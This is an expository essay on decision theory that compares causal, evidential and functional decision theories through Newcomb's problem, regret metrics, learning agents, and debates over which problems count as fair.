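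Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning task if the predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxing pays far more on average, so a competent learner will take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which standard learning algorithms chose the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

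Bell and colleagues consider a different predictor more realistic for AI systems. Someone with a program's source code may know how likely it is to take each action, but not the outcome of each random draw. In this setting they study value-based learners, which estimate each action's value and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate.

They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are still the best ones once the environment has adjusted to that policy. The theorem has two conditions:

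- The probability of choosing an action whose estimate is clearly below the highest must shrink to zero.
- If the policy converges, the estimates must converge to the actions' true values under that policy.

Standard algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the condition on estimates if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and it updates its estimates at a suitable rate. The idea of the proof is that if the learner settled on a policy under which another action was better, it would eventually discover this by continuing to try every action, and would change its policy.

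In the repeated Newcomb problem, only p = 0 is ratifiable. At any higher p, the agent sometimes takes a₁ although a₂ gives a higher reward. At p = 0, both actions give a reward of 1/4, so neither is better. A learner that meets the conditions can therefore converge only to the policy with the lowest total reward, 250 over 1,000 rounds.

A learner that explores less can do better. If its estimates are accurate only for actions it keeps trying, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes have the same value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition. A learner that gives up on a₂ early can therefore take a₁ forever and get 0.75 per round, because it never finds out that a₂ would yield 1.

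The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy converges. For example, a learner might average all its past rewards from each action, favour the action with the higher average, and try the other in 1% of rounds. While it favours a₁, p is 0.99, so a₁ yields a reward of about 0.745 and a₂ yields about 0.99. Once a₂ has the higher average, the learner favours it and p drops to 0.01. The reward from a₂ then falls to about 0.26, which soon lowers its average, and the learner returns to a₁.

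By the formulas, this learner takes a₁ in about 985 of every 1,000 rounds and collects a total reward of about 745. If it instead starts by favouring a₂, it stays there, because a₂ then yields 0.2575 per round and a₁ only 0.255. A few early rewards can therefore leave two copies of the same algorithm with very different total rewards.

This example is consistent with Bell and colleagues' result on learners that explore less and less often. If the share of rounds that such a learner gives to each action converges, every action with a positive share in the limit must yield the same reward when the learner always takes it. Always taking a₁ yields 0.75 and always taking a₂ yields 0.25, so the learner must take one of the two in almost every round. Bell and colleagues' conditions allow that action to be a₁, even though the learner keeps switching back to a₂ for short periods and its policy never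 converges.

### Low external regret leads to stable policies

The connection between external regret and ratifiable policies also appears in research on performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. A model is performatively stable, the counterpart of being ratifiable, if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm with low external regret leads to approximate stability. If the algorithm produces T models with total regret R, a model chosen at random from them is within R/T of being stable.

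In the repeated Newcomb problem, the lower an agent's external regret, the closer its reward per round has to be to the minimum of 0.25. An agent whose regret averages 0.0025 per round can't have an average p above 0.1, and so can't earn more than about 0.32 per round.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, explain how repeated retraining produces this result. At each step, the usual algorithms treat the environment created by the last policy as fixed and look for the best policy in it. At p = 1/2, a₁ yields 0.5 and a₂ yields 0.625, so the agent would move to p = 0. The stable policy these algorithms find can be worse than the best policy by an amount that more training doesn't reduce.

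Chen and Huang's own algorithm measures how the total reward changes when the policy changes slightly. In the Newcomb problem, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.5625 to 0.61, so such an algorithm would move towards a₁. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches the best policy if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for randomness is large enough compared with that response. But the bonus counts towards the policy's value, so the policy the algorithm finds may earn somewhat less than the highest possible reward.

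Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. Such a learner could treat p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 as eleven arms. Each arm would have a fixed mean, so the problem would be an ordinary bandit again, and the learner would find p = 1. But this works only if the environment responds to the particular p being tried. If the predictor responds only to the average p across all the arms, it sets the same rewards for every trial, and p = 0 looks best.

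### When the best policy is also ratifiable

External regret and reward can rank the same policy best even when the environment contains a predictor. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he expects the traveller to choose. Bell and colleagues use a version in which Death sometimes spares people in Aleppo. If q is the traveller's probability of fleeing, the expected reward is 10 − 5q for Aleppo and 10q for Damascus.

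| Probability of fleeing to Aleppo | Expected reward | External regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Fleeing with probability 2/3 has the highest reward and no external regret, and it is the only ratifiable policy. Reward and external regret rank some other policies differently. Fleeing with probability 0.8 has a higher reward than fleeing with probability 1/2, but also more external regret.

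Learners don't always find the best policy even here. Bell and colleagues simulated softmax learners, which favour actions with higher estimates, more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. In at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds each for every cooling schedule, the learners reliably reached the 2/3 policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. A learner that always favours one action and occasionally tries the other can't converge to that policy, because it never chooses with probabilities near 2/3 and 1/3.

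Some problems have several ratifiable policies with different rewards. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, and all three have zero external regret, but they earn 2, 1 and 0.67 per round on average.

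### An agent that knew how accurate the predictor was

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that compares policies directly (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every hypothesis. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis. The study is a small proof of concept for a workshop, limited to simple games whose state doesn't change.

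In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and a predictor with α = 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's expected reward is

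10 × [(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p if α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the predictor was more accurate than this and two when it was less accurate, and its average reward matched the best possible.

The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that there was nothing to learn. Because the agent had no uncertainty about the set-up, its worst-case rule made no difference, and any program that maximised the formula above would have played the same way. In the abstract, the researchers claim better results than classical decision theories, but they acknowledge that an EDT agent also one-boxes in this problem. They object that EDT does so without modelling the causes correctly.

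The metrics also rank the policies differently in this game. With a 90% accurate predictor, always taking one box earns an expected $9,000 over 1,000 rounds, and always taking both earns $2,000. Since the second box adds $1 regardless of the forecast, the one-boxing policy has an external regret of $1,000 and the two-boxing policy has none.

A separate experiment tested worst-case regret without a predictor. An unknown mechanism reset the success rates of two arms each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. Its regret over 1,000 rounds can't exceed 300, which it reaches if arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 is at 0.4 in every round. An agent that always chose arm 1 could have a regret of 500.

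The classical agents in this comparison were each certain that the success rates lay at one corner of the permitted ranges, and some chose arm 1 as a result. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all permitted rates equally likely would also choose arm 2. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen prior more than an advantage over Bayesian agents in general.

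The policy with the best worst-case reward doesn't always have the lowest worst-case regret. If arm 1's reward could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 and arm 2's from 0.4 to 0.5, the infra-Bayesian rule would still choose arm 2. Its regret could be as high as 0.5 per round, compared with at most 0.2 for always choosing arm 1.

In the last experiment, the agents had to learn which of two arms paid more often, with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with an estimate of that probability. The figures are median regrets against the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

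| Agent | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, correct estimate of the risk | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian, estimate of 1% | 609.6 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety, but no better than one that estimated the risk correctly. In mostly safe worlds, it avoided the better arm almost every time and had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent. Which agent has less regret therefore depends on how common risky worlds are, which the infra-Bayesian agent does not estimate. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret bounds are still linear.

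### How a causal theorist reads the results

A follower of CDT can accept all the figures for the repeated Newcomb problem. Once the predictor has read p, switching from a₁ to a₂ in a given round gains p/4, and external regret is the sum of these missed gains. But setting p before the predictor reads it is like choosing which program to install. The best choice under CDT is then p = 1, and the right causal measure is regret against the best policy.

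Neal mentions a variant by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor that expects an agent to take one box with probability p puts the million in the box with probability p. EDT recommends p = 1, but CDT recommends p = 0 because the agent decides after the predictor has filled the box. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on when the agent chooses p.

In each round, the infra-Bayesian agent first selected a policy, which the program passed to the simulated predictor to use in making its forecast. The choice of policy was therefore a cause of what the box contained. A causal agent that understood this and chose among the same policies would also have taken one box, so the experiment isn't evidence against CDT. Aryal and colleagues describe a CDT agent that misses the large reward, but that agent decides after the predictor's move.

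Causal theorists can explain why value-based learners may end up two-boxing. When the learner tries an action at random, the predictor has already set the rewards without knowing the outcome of the draw, so each trial is a randomised experiment. From these trials, the learner correctly learns that a₂ yields more reward than a₁ in the current environment. On this reading, the learner is right about every choice, and it ends up with little reward because the environment gives less to agents that act on this knowledge. Evidential theorists will answer that an agent that can foresee this should not want to learn in that way.

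Where the predictor forecasts every action, a causal theorist would object that the learner's average rewards are confounded, as they were in the clinic, because whatever the predictor looked at influenced both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. To find the causal effect, an experimenter would have to assign people one box or two by a coin flip that the predictor can't foresee. The people assigned both boxes would then receive $1,000 more on average.

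Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor might sort people into categories by traits such as education and blood pressure, then predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Nothing someone thinks in front of the boxes can change their category, so Neal concludes that they should take both. He argues that this holds even if the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

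Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating each person's thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, people facing the boxes can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A decision made in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. For someone who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares only about the original's money, taking one box has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so CDT recommends it. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, Neal finds that choosing at random may be the best policy.

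## Whether any metric can be neutral between decision theories

A causal theorist can accept every total in the repeated Newcomb problem and still take both boxes, so the totals can't settle the dispute until people agree on which of them measures success. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind the theory of bounded inductive rationality, argues in a blog post, *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, that decision theorists have no agreed metric for judging which theory does better, even on a single problem. He calls the search for one "decision theory-complete", adapting a term that computer scientists use for problems whose solution would also solve a class of others. He suspects that settling on a metric is about as hard as settling on a theory, because it is fairly easy to get from a plausible metric to a plausible theory.

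A short construction makes the link concrete. Let V(a) be the value that a theory assigns to option a, and define the regret of a as

max V(b) − V(a),

where the maximum covers every available option b. Anyone who follows the theory then has zero regret in every decision. Conversely, anyone who has a score for each option can choose the option with the best expected score, and that rule is a decision theory. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the regrets are as follows.

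| Values used | Regret of taking one box | Regret of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional means (EDT) | $0 | $979,000 |
| Interventional means (CDT) | $1,000 | $0 |

Metrics can still reveal when someone applies a theory badly, and the two rows are the same wherever the theories agree, as in an ordinary bandit problem. Someone who is more confident in a metric than in any theory may also use the metric to choose a theory, but that argument persuades only people who already accept the metric.

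Jesse Clifton and a co-author are similarly sceptical of appeals to "winning" or "good performance". They argue that, without further substantive assumptions, such a standard either counts a very wide range of beliefs and decisions as rational or sets an objective unrelated to what the agent ultimately wants. Regret can go wrong in both ways. Sublinear regret is a lenient standard, since one policy can meet it with a hundred times the regret of another. Achieving the lowest possible external regret is a strict standard, but in the repeated Newcomb problem the agent that meets it earns the least.

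### What it means to choose differently

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay from an online forum, goes further and denies that there is a fact about which theory is best. It compares the debate to an argument over the best programming language rather than one over the chemical structure of benzene. A theory is supposed to be better if its recommendations lead to better outcomes. Because a physical agent does whatever its make-up and the laws of physics determine, comparing theories this way requires imagining a change somewhere, and the essay lists eight ways of reading the comparison.

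Suppose a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice in Newcomb's problem. The predictor didn't foresee the miracle, so the contents of the box stay the same and taking both boxes is better. If we instead compare people who actually take one box with people who actually take both, the one-boxers do better. One-boxing is also better if the miracle changes the agent's make-up before the predictor examines it. We could also compare how agents do if they apply a theory, or how programmers do if they believe in it.

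The essay separates these further readings by imagining demons who punish people for using a particular theory. For instance, a perfect predictor might run the usual game but fine anyone who reached a decision by EDT $2,000,000. If one in ten one-boxers used EDT, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $1,000, while followers of EDT would lose $1,000,000 each. One-boxing, the act that EDT recommends, would then have the best average payoff, even though people who applied EDT would do worst. If the demon fined programmers for believing in EDT, the most successful programmer would reject the theory but still write one-boxing software.

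The essay also warns against trusting intuitions about choices that an agent can't make. Its example is "Floating Decision Theory", which recommends that someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but nobody would count this in the theory's favour. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem has a similar defect, because it treats the choice as free while assuming that the predictor already knows it.

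This argument may prove too much. The essay concedes that, apart from quantum randomness, every real choice is equally fixed by physics, including the website's choice of headline. Yet nobody doubts that headline A is better. All the readings give that result, because changing the act, the habit or the software leads to the same clicks. An evaluator needs to specify which of these is changed only when the readings give different results.

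A causal theorist can also deny that the question is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good decision as one that aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. On that description, the relevant counterfactual changes the act but holds its causes fixed. The anti-realist will reply that defining a good decision this way guarantees that CDT wins.

One commenter on the essay compares decision theory to chemistry. People once had several useful ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that none was best, until modern chemistry proved far more accurate and useful than the rest. The commenter sees probability theory and game theory as similar advances, and thinks another may follow. A second commenter accepts the comparison only if decision theory is meant to build useful agents or make predictions, and doubts that most of the debate has that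 purpose.

### Letting the theories compete

An obvious test is to put followers of each theory into a simulated world and see who ends up with the most. *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment* describes such a test for functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. FDT tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Its followers take one box because the predictor's forecast depends on their procedure. They also pet the kitten, since their procedure has no effect on whether they have the parasite. The paper reports that FDT performs well.

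The result of any tournament depends on its mix of problems. Suppose a tournament combines Newcomb's problem, where EDT's followers average $979,000 more than CDT's, with a version of the smoking case where EDT's followers give up a harmless pleasure worth $1,000. If the organiser assigns theories at random, EDT comes out ahead whenever Newcomb's problem makes up more than one round in 980. If the pleasure is worth $979,000, EDT comes out ahead only when Newcomb's problem makes up more than half the rounds.

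The opponents matter as well. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of tit-for-tat, let some programs always cooperate and the rest always defect. If each program meets its own kind with probability s, the averages are

- cooperators: 0.6s
- defectors: 0.2s + 1.0(1 − s).

Cooperators earn more if s is above about 0.71. An organiser who groups similar programs therefore gets a different winner from one who pairs programs at random.

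*How can we compare decision theories?* argues that no decision theory could do best in every problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best strategy against an opponent that always defects is never to cooperate, but that does worse than cooperating against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Similarly, if theories A and B recommend different acts in some problem, a predictor can simulate the agent in that problem and put $1,000,000 in an envelope only if the agent chose B's act, so followers of A find the envelope empty. The post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for a class of problems, presumably the ones that agents are likely to face.

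In the comments, some readers answer that an agent should estimate how likely each problem is and do what works best on average, which again requires a prior. One reader wants the theory that does best under the true distribution of future problems, while another replies that probability depends on what one knows and that no true distribution exists. In a bandit problem, a regret bound that holds for every set of click rates can satisfy people with different priors. A tournament has no such guarantee, because its result depends on which problems are included.

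Even an agreed list would not change the mind of a causal decision theorist. The organiser loads each program before the simulated predictors read it, so the tournament compares programs. A causal decision theorist already expects one-boxing programs to collect more money under those rules.

### Excluding unfair problems

Defenders of FDT respond to the problem of rigged contests by excluding some contests. A critic in the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. The reply is that one can invent such a law against any theory, so we learn nothing about FDT in particular from it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in dilemmas where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand.

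The requirement of accurate beliefs excludes deception. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* shows what happens without it, using two games in which the predictor simulates the agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem and then offers the real agent different boxes. The million is there in "Newcomb's Apology" if the simulated agent took one box, and in "Newcomb's Revenge" if it took both. The real agent knows that its present choice no longer affects the forecast, so it takes both boxes under either theory.

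| | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For every game that punishes one theory in this way, someone can invent an opposite game that rewards it. Bans on deception and on rewarding people for the theory they believe in seem reasonable to both sides.

The condition that the outcome depend only on the agent's behaviour is harder to agree on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what kind of dependence this means. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it isn't, a causal theorist will say that the standard Newcomb problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that defenders of FDT have no independent test by which their theory always wins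 on fair problems.

The disagreement is easy to locate in the payoff. Let f be 1 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the agent takes the second box and 0 otherwise. The agent receives

$1,000,000 × f + $1,000 × b.

A causal theorist credits the decision only with the term in b. The two-boxer in the dialogue *Why one-box?* takes this view, arguing that the agent's type at the time of the prediction also influences its winnings, so the agent that wins the most may not have made the decision that wins the most. A defender of FDT credits the agent with both terms, since the forecast tracks its decision procedure.

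Those who consider Newcomb's problem fair add that it is normal to be treated according to what one would do. Employers and lenders routinely judge people by their character, and Newcomb's predictor does the same with unusual accuracy. This is a good reason to care about the problem. But causal decision theorists already agree that a trustworthy character is worth having, and this doesn't make it rational to turn down the second box once the prediction has been made. Whether CDT loses on the class of fair problems depends largely on whether that class includes Newcomb's problem, so people who disagree about CDT will also disagree about what the class should include.

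### Counting only the rewards received

Another proposal is to ignore hypothetical rewards and count only the rewards agents actually received. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that this standard favors EDT. An agent that repeats whichever action has had the highest average reward in similar situations follows EDT, because the average reward after an action estimates the expected reward given that action. Oesterheld describes the result as trivial to prove but notes that people often find it surprising.

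An evaluator who uses only received rewards cannot remove confounding unless someone randomises. Defenders of this restriction can say that received rewards are at least observable, whereas the causal score depends on boxes that nobody chose. But the clinic's records were also observable, and relying on them would have meant choosing the wrong drug.

The evaluator also has to choose whose rewards to average. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner fears termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. Paying doesn't affect the termites. Some writers have suggested running the experiment with real people to show that EDT gives the wrong advice. With 1,000 people following each policy and termites in half of each group's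 houses, the results would be as follows:

| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive a letter | 500 | 500 |
| Average loss among those people | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all 1,000 | $500,500 | $500,000 |

Among people who get the letter, every refuser has termites and no payer does. An EDT agent who has just opened the letter uses the middle row and pays. An agent choosing a policy in advance uses the bottom row and refuses, as CDT also recommends. In Newcomb's problem, however, averaging over everyone who follows a policy favours one-boxing, which CDT rejects. That average therefore corresponds to a third position, which selects whole policies, and an evaluator who adopts it isn't neutral.

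### Judging agents by what they can learn

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks that philosophers and AI researchers have posed the question badly by giving the agent a finished model of the world, such as a causal diagram, and then asking how it should choose. Kosoy argues that learning and deciding can't be separated like this, because a type of model is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that type. Researchers would instead judge agents by how well they learn to act in a class of environments, without first assuming a causal model.

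The approach has a clear advantage in Newcomb's problem. In the usual description, the agent is told that the predictor is reliable, and the two sides argue about how the agent should represent that fact. A learner has to find out from experience, and it can discover that one-boxing pays more without deciding whether its choice "causes" the money to be there.

When the predictor reads only the probability of one-boxing, the value-based learners studied by Bell and colleagues correctly learn which action yields more reward in their current environment, while a learner that tries out whole policies can learn which policy yields more. To rank these learners, an evaluator must first decide whether to measure regret against the best action or the best policy, which is again a choice of comparator.

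A follower of Kosoy's approach can reply that a good learner should consider both possibilities and test them. This turns part of a philosophical dispute into an empirical question about how the environment responds, which is progress. Testing works less well when an agent can't reverse a decision's consequences or faces the decision only once. Neal understands Newcomb's problem as a decision faced only once.

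### Choosing an act and choosing a program

Choosing which software to install is a different decision from choosing which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, even if the software will later face the same boxes. If a predictor reads a company's program after installation, the choice of program influences the forecast, so an engineer who follows causal decision theory and one who follows evidential decision theory will both install a program that takes one box. They can also both score programs by regret against the best policy.

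While teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, Schwarz noticed how easily people confuse choosing between the boxes with committing to one-boxing in advance. Few of the students who favoured one box followed EDT. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They were arguing for a commitment to one-boxing. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that one should make this commitment before the prediction, but treats this as a different choice from the one in the original problem.

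Many design questions then become empirical. Schwarz gives blackmail as one example of a situation where it would be better to be irrational. Suppose hush money costs 10 and exposure costs 50. Blackmailers who read a program first will leave it alone if it never pays, but those who don't read it will threaten it and carry out the threat. If a share r of potential blackmailers read the program, a refusing program loses 50 × (1 − r) per blackmailer on average, and a paying program loses 10. Refusing is better if r is above 0.8. Engineers from both camps can do this calculation, but they need to find out what share of blackmailers can read the program.

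A causal theorist may still call the installed program's individual acts irrational. This matters in practice because a program that reconsiders each choice by causal decision theory (CDT) will take both boxes once the forecast is fixed. To benefit from one-boxing, the engineer has to install a program that either won't reconsider or doesn't reason by CDT.

The engineers' agreement also depends on when the predictors make their forecasts. A predictor might have made its forecast before the company wrote the program, perhaps by studying the company's earlier products. Suppose a program will face 100 perfect predictors, of which 80 read it after installation and 20 made their forecasts before it was written. Let F be the total amount already in the opaque boxes of those 20 predictors.

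| Program | Causal estimate | Evidential estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $80,000,000 + F | $100,000,000 |
| Take one box only if the forecast came after installation | $80,020,000 + F | $80,020,000 |
| Always take both | $100,000 + F | $100,000 |

Both engineers rank the habitual two-boxer last. The causal engineer prefers the program that checks the date, because it collects an extra $20,000 from boxes whose contents the installation can't change. The evidential engineer takes installing that program as a sign that the 20 early boxes are empty.

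The same disagreement can arise without a predictor, when two companies separately write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards given earlier. If neither program can read the other, a causal engineer installs defection, because it earns more whatever the other company has done. An evidential engineer who is 90% sure that the other company will make the same choice installs cooperation, because its expected reward is 0.54, compared with 0.28 for defection.
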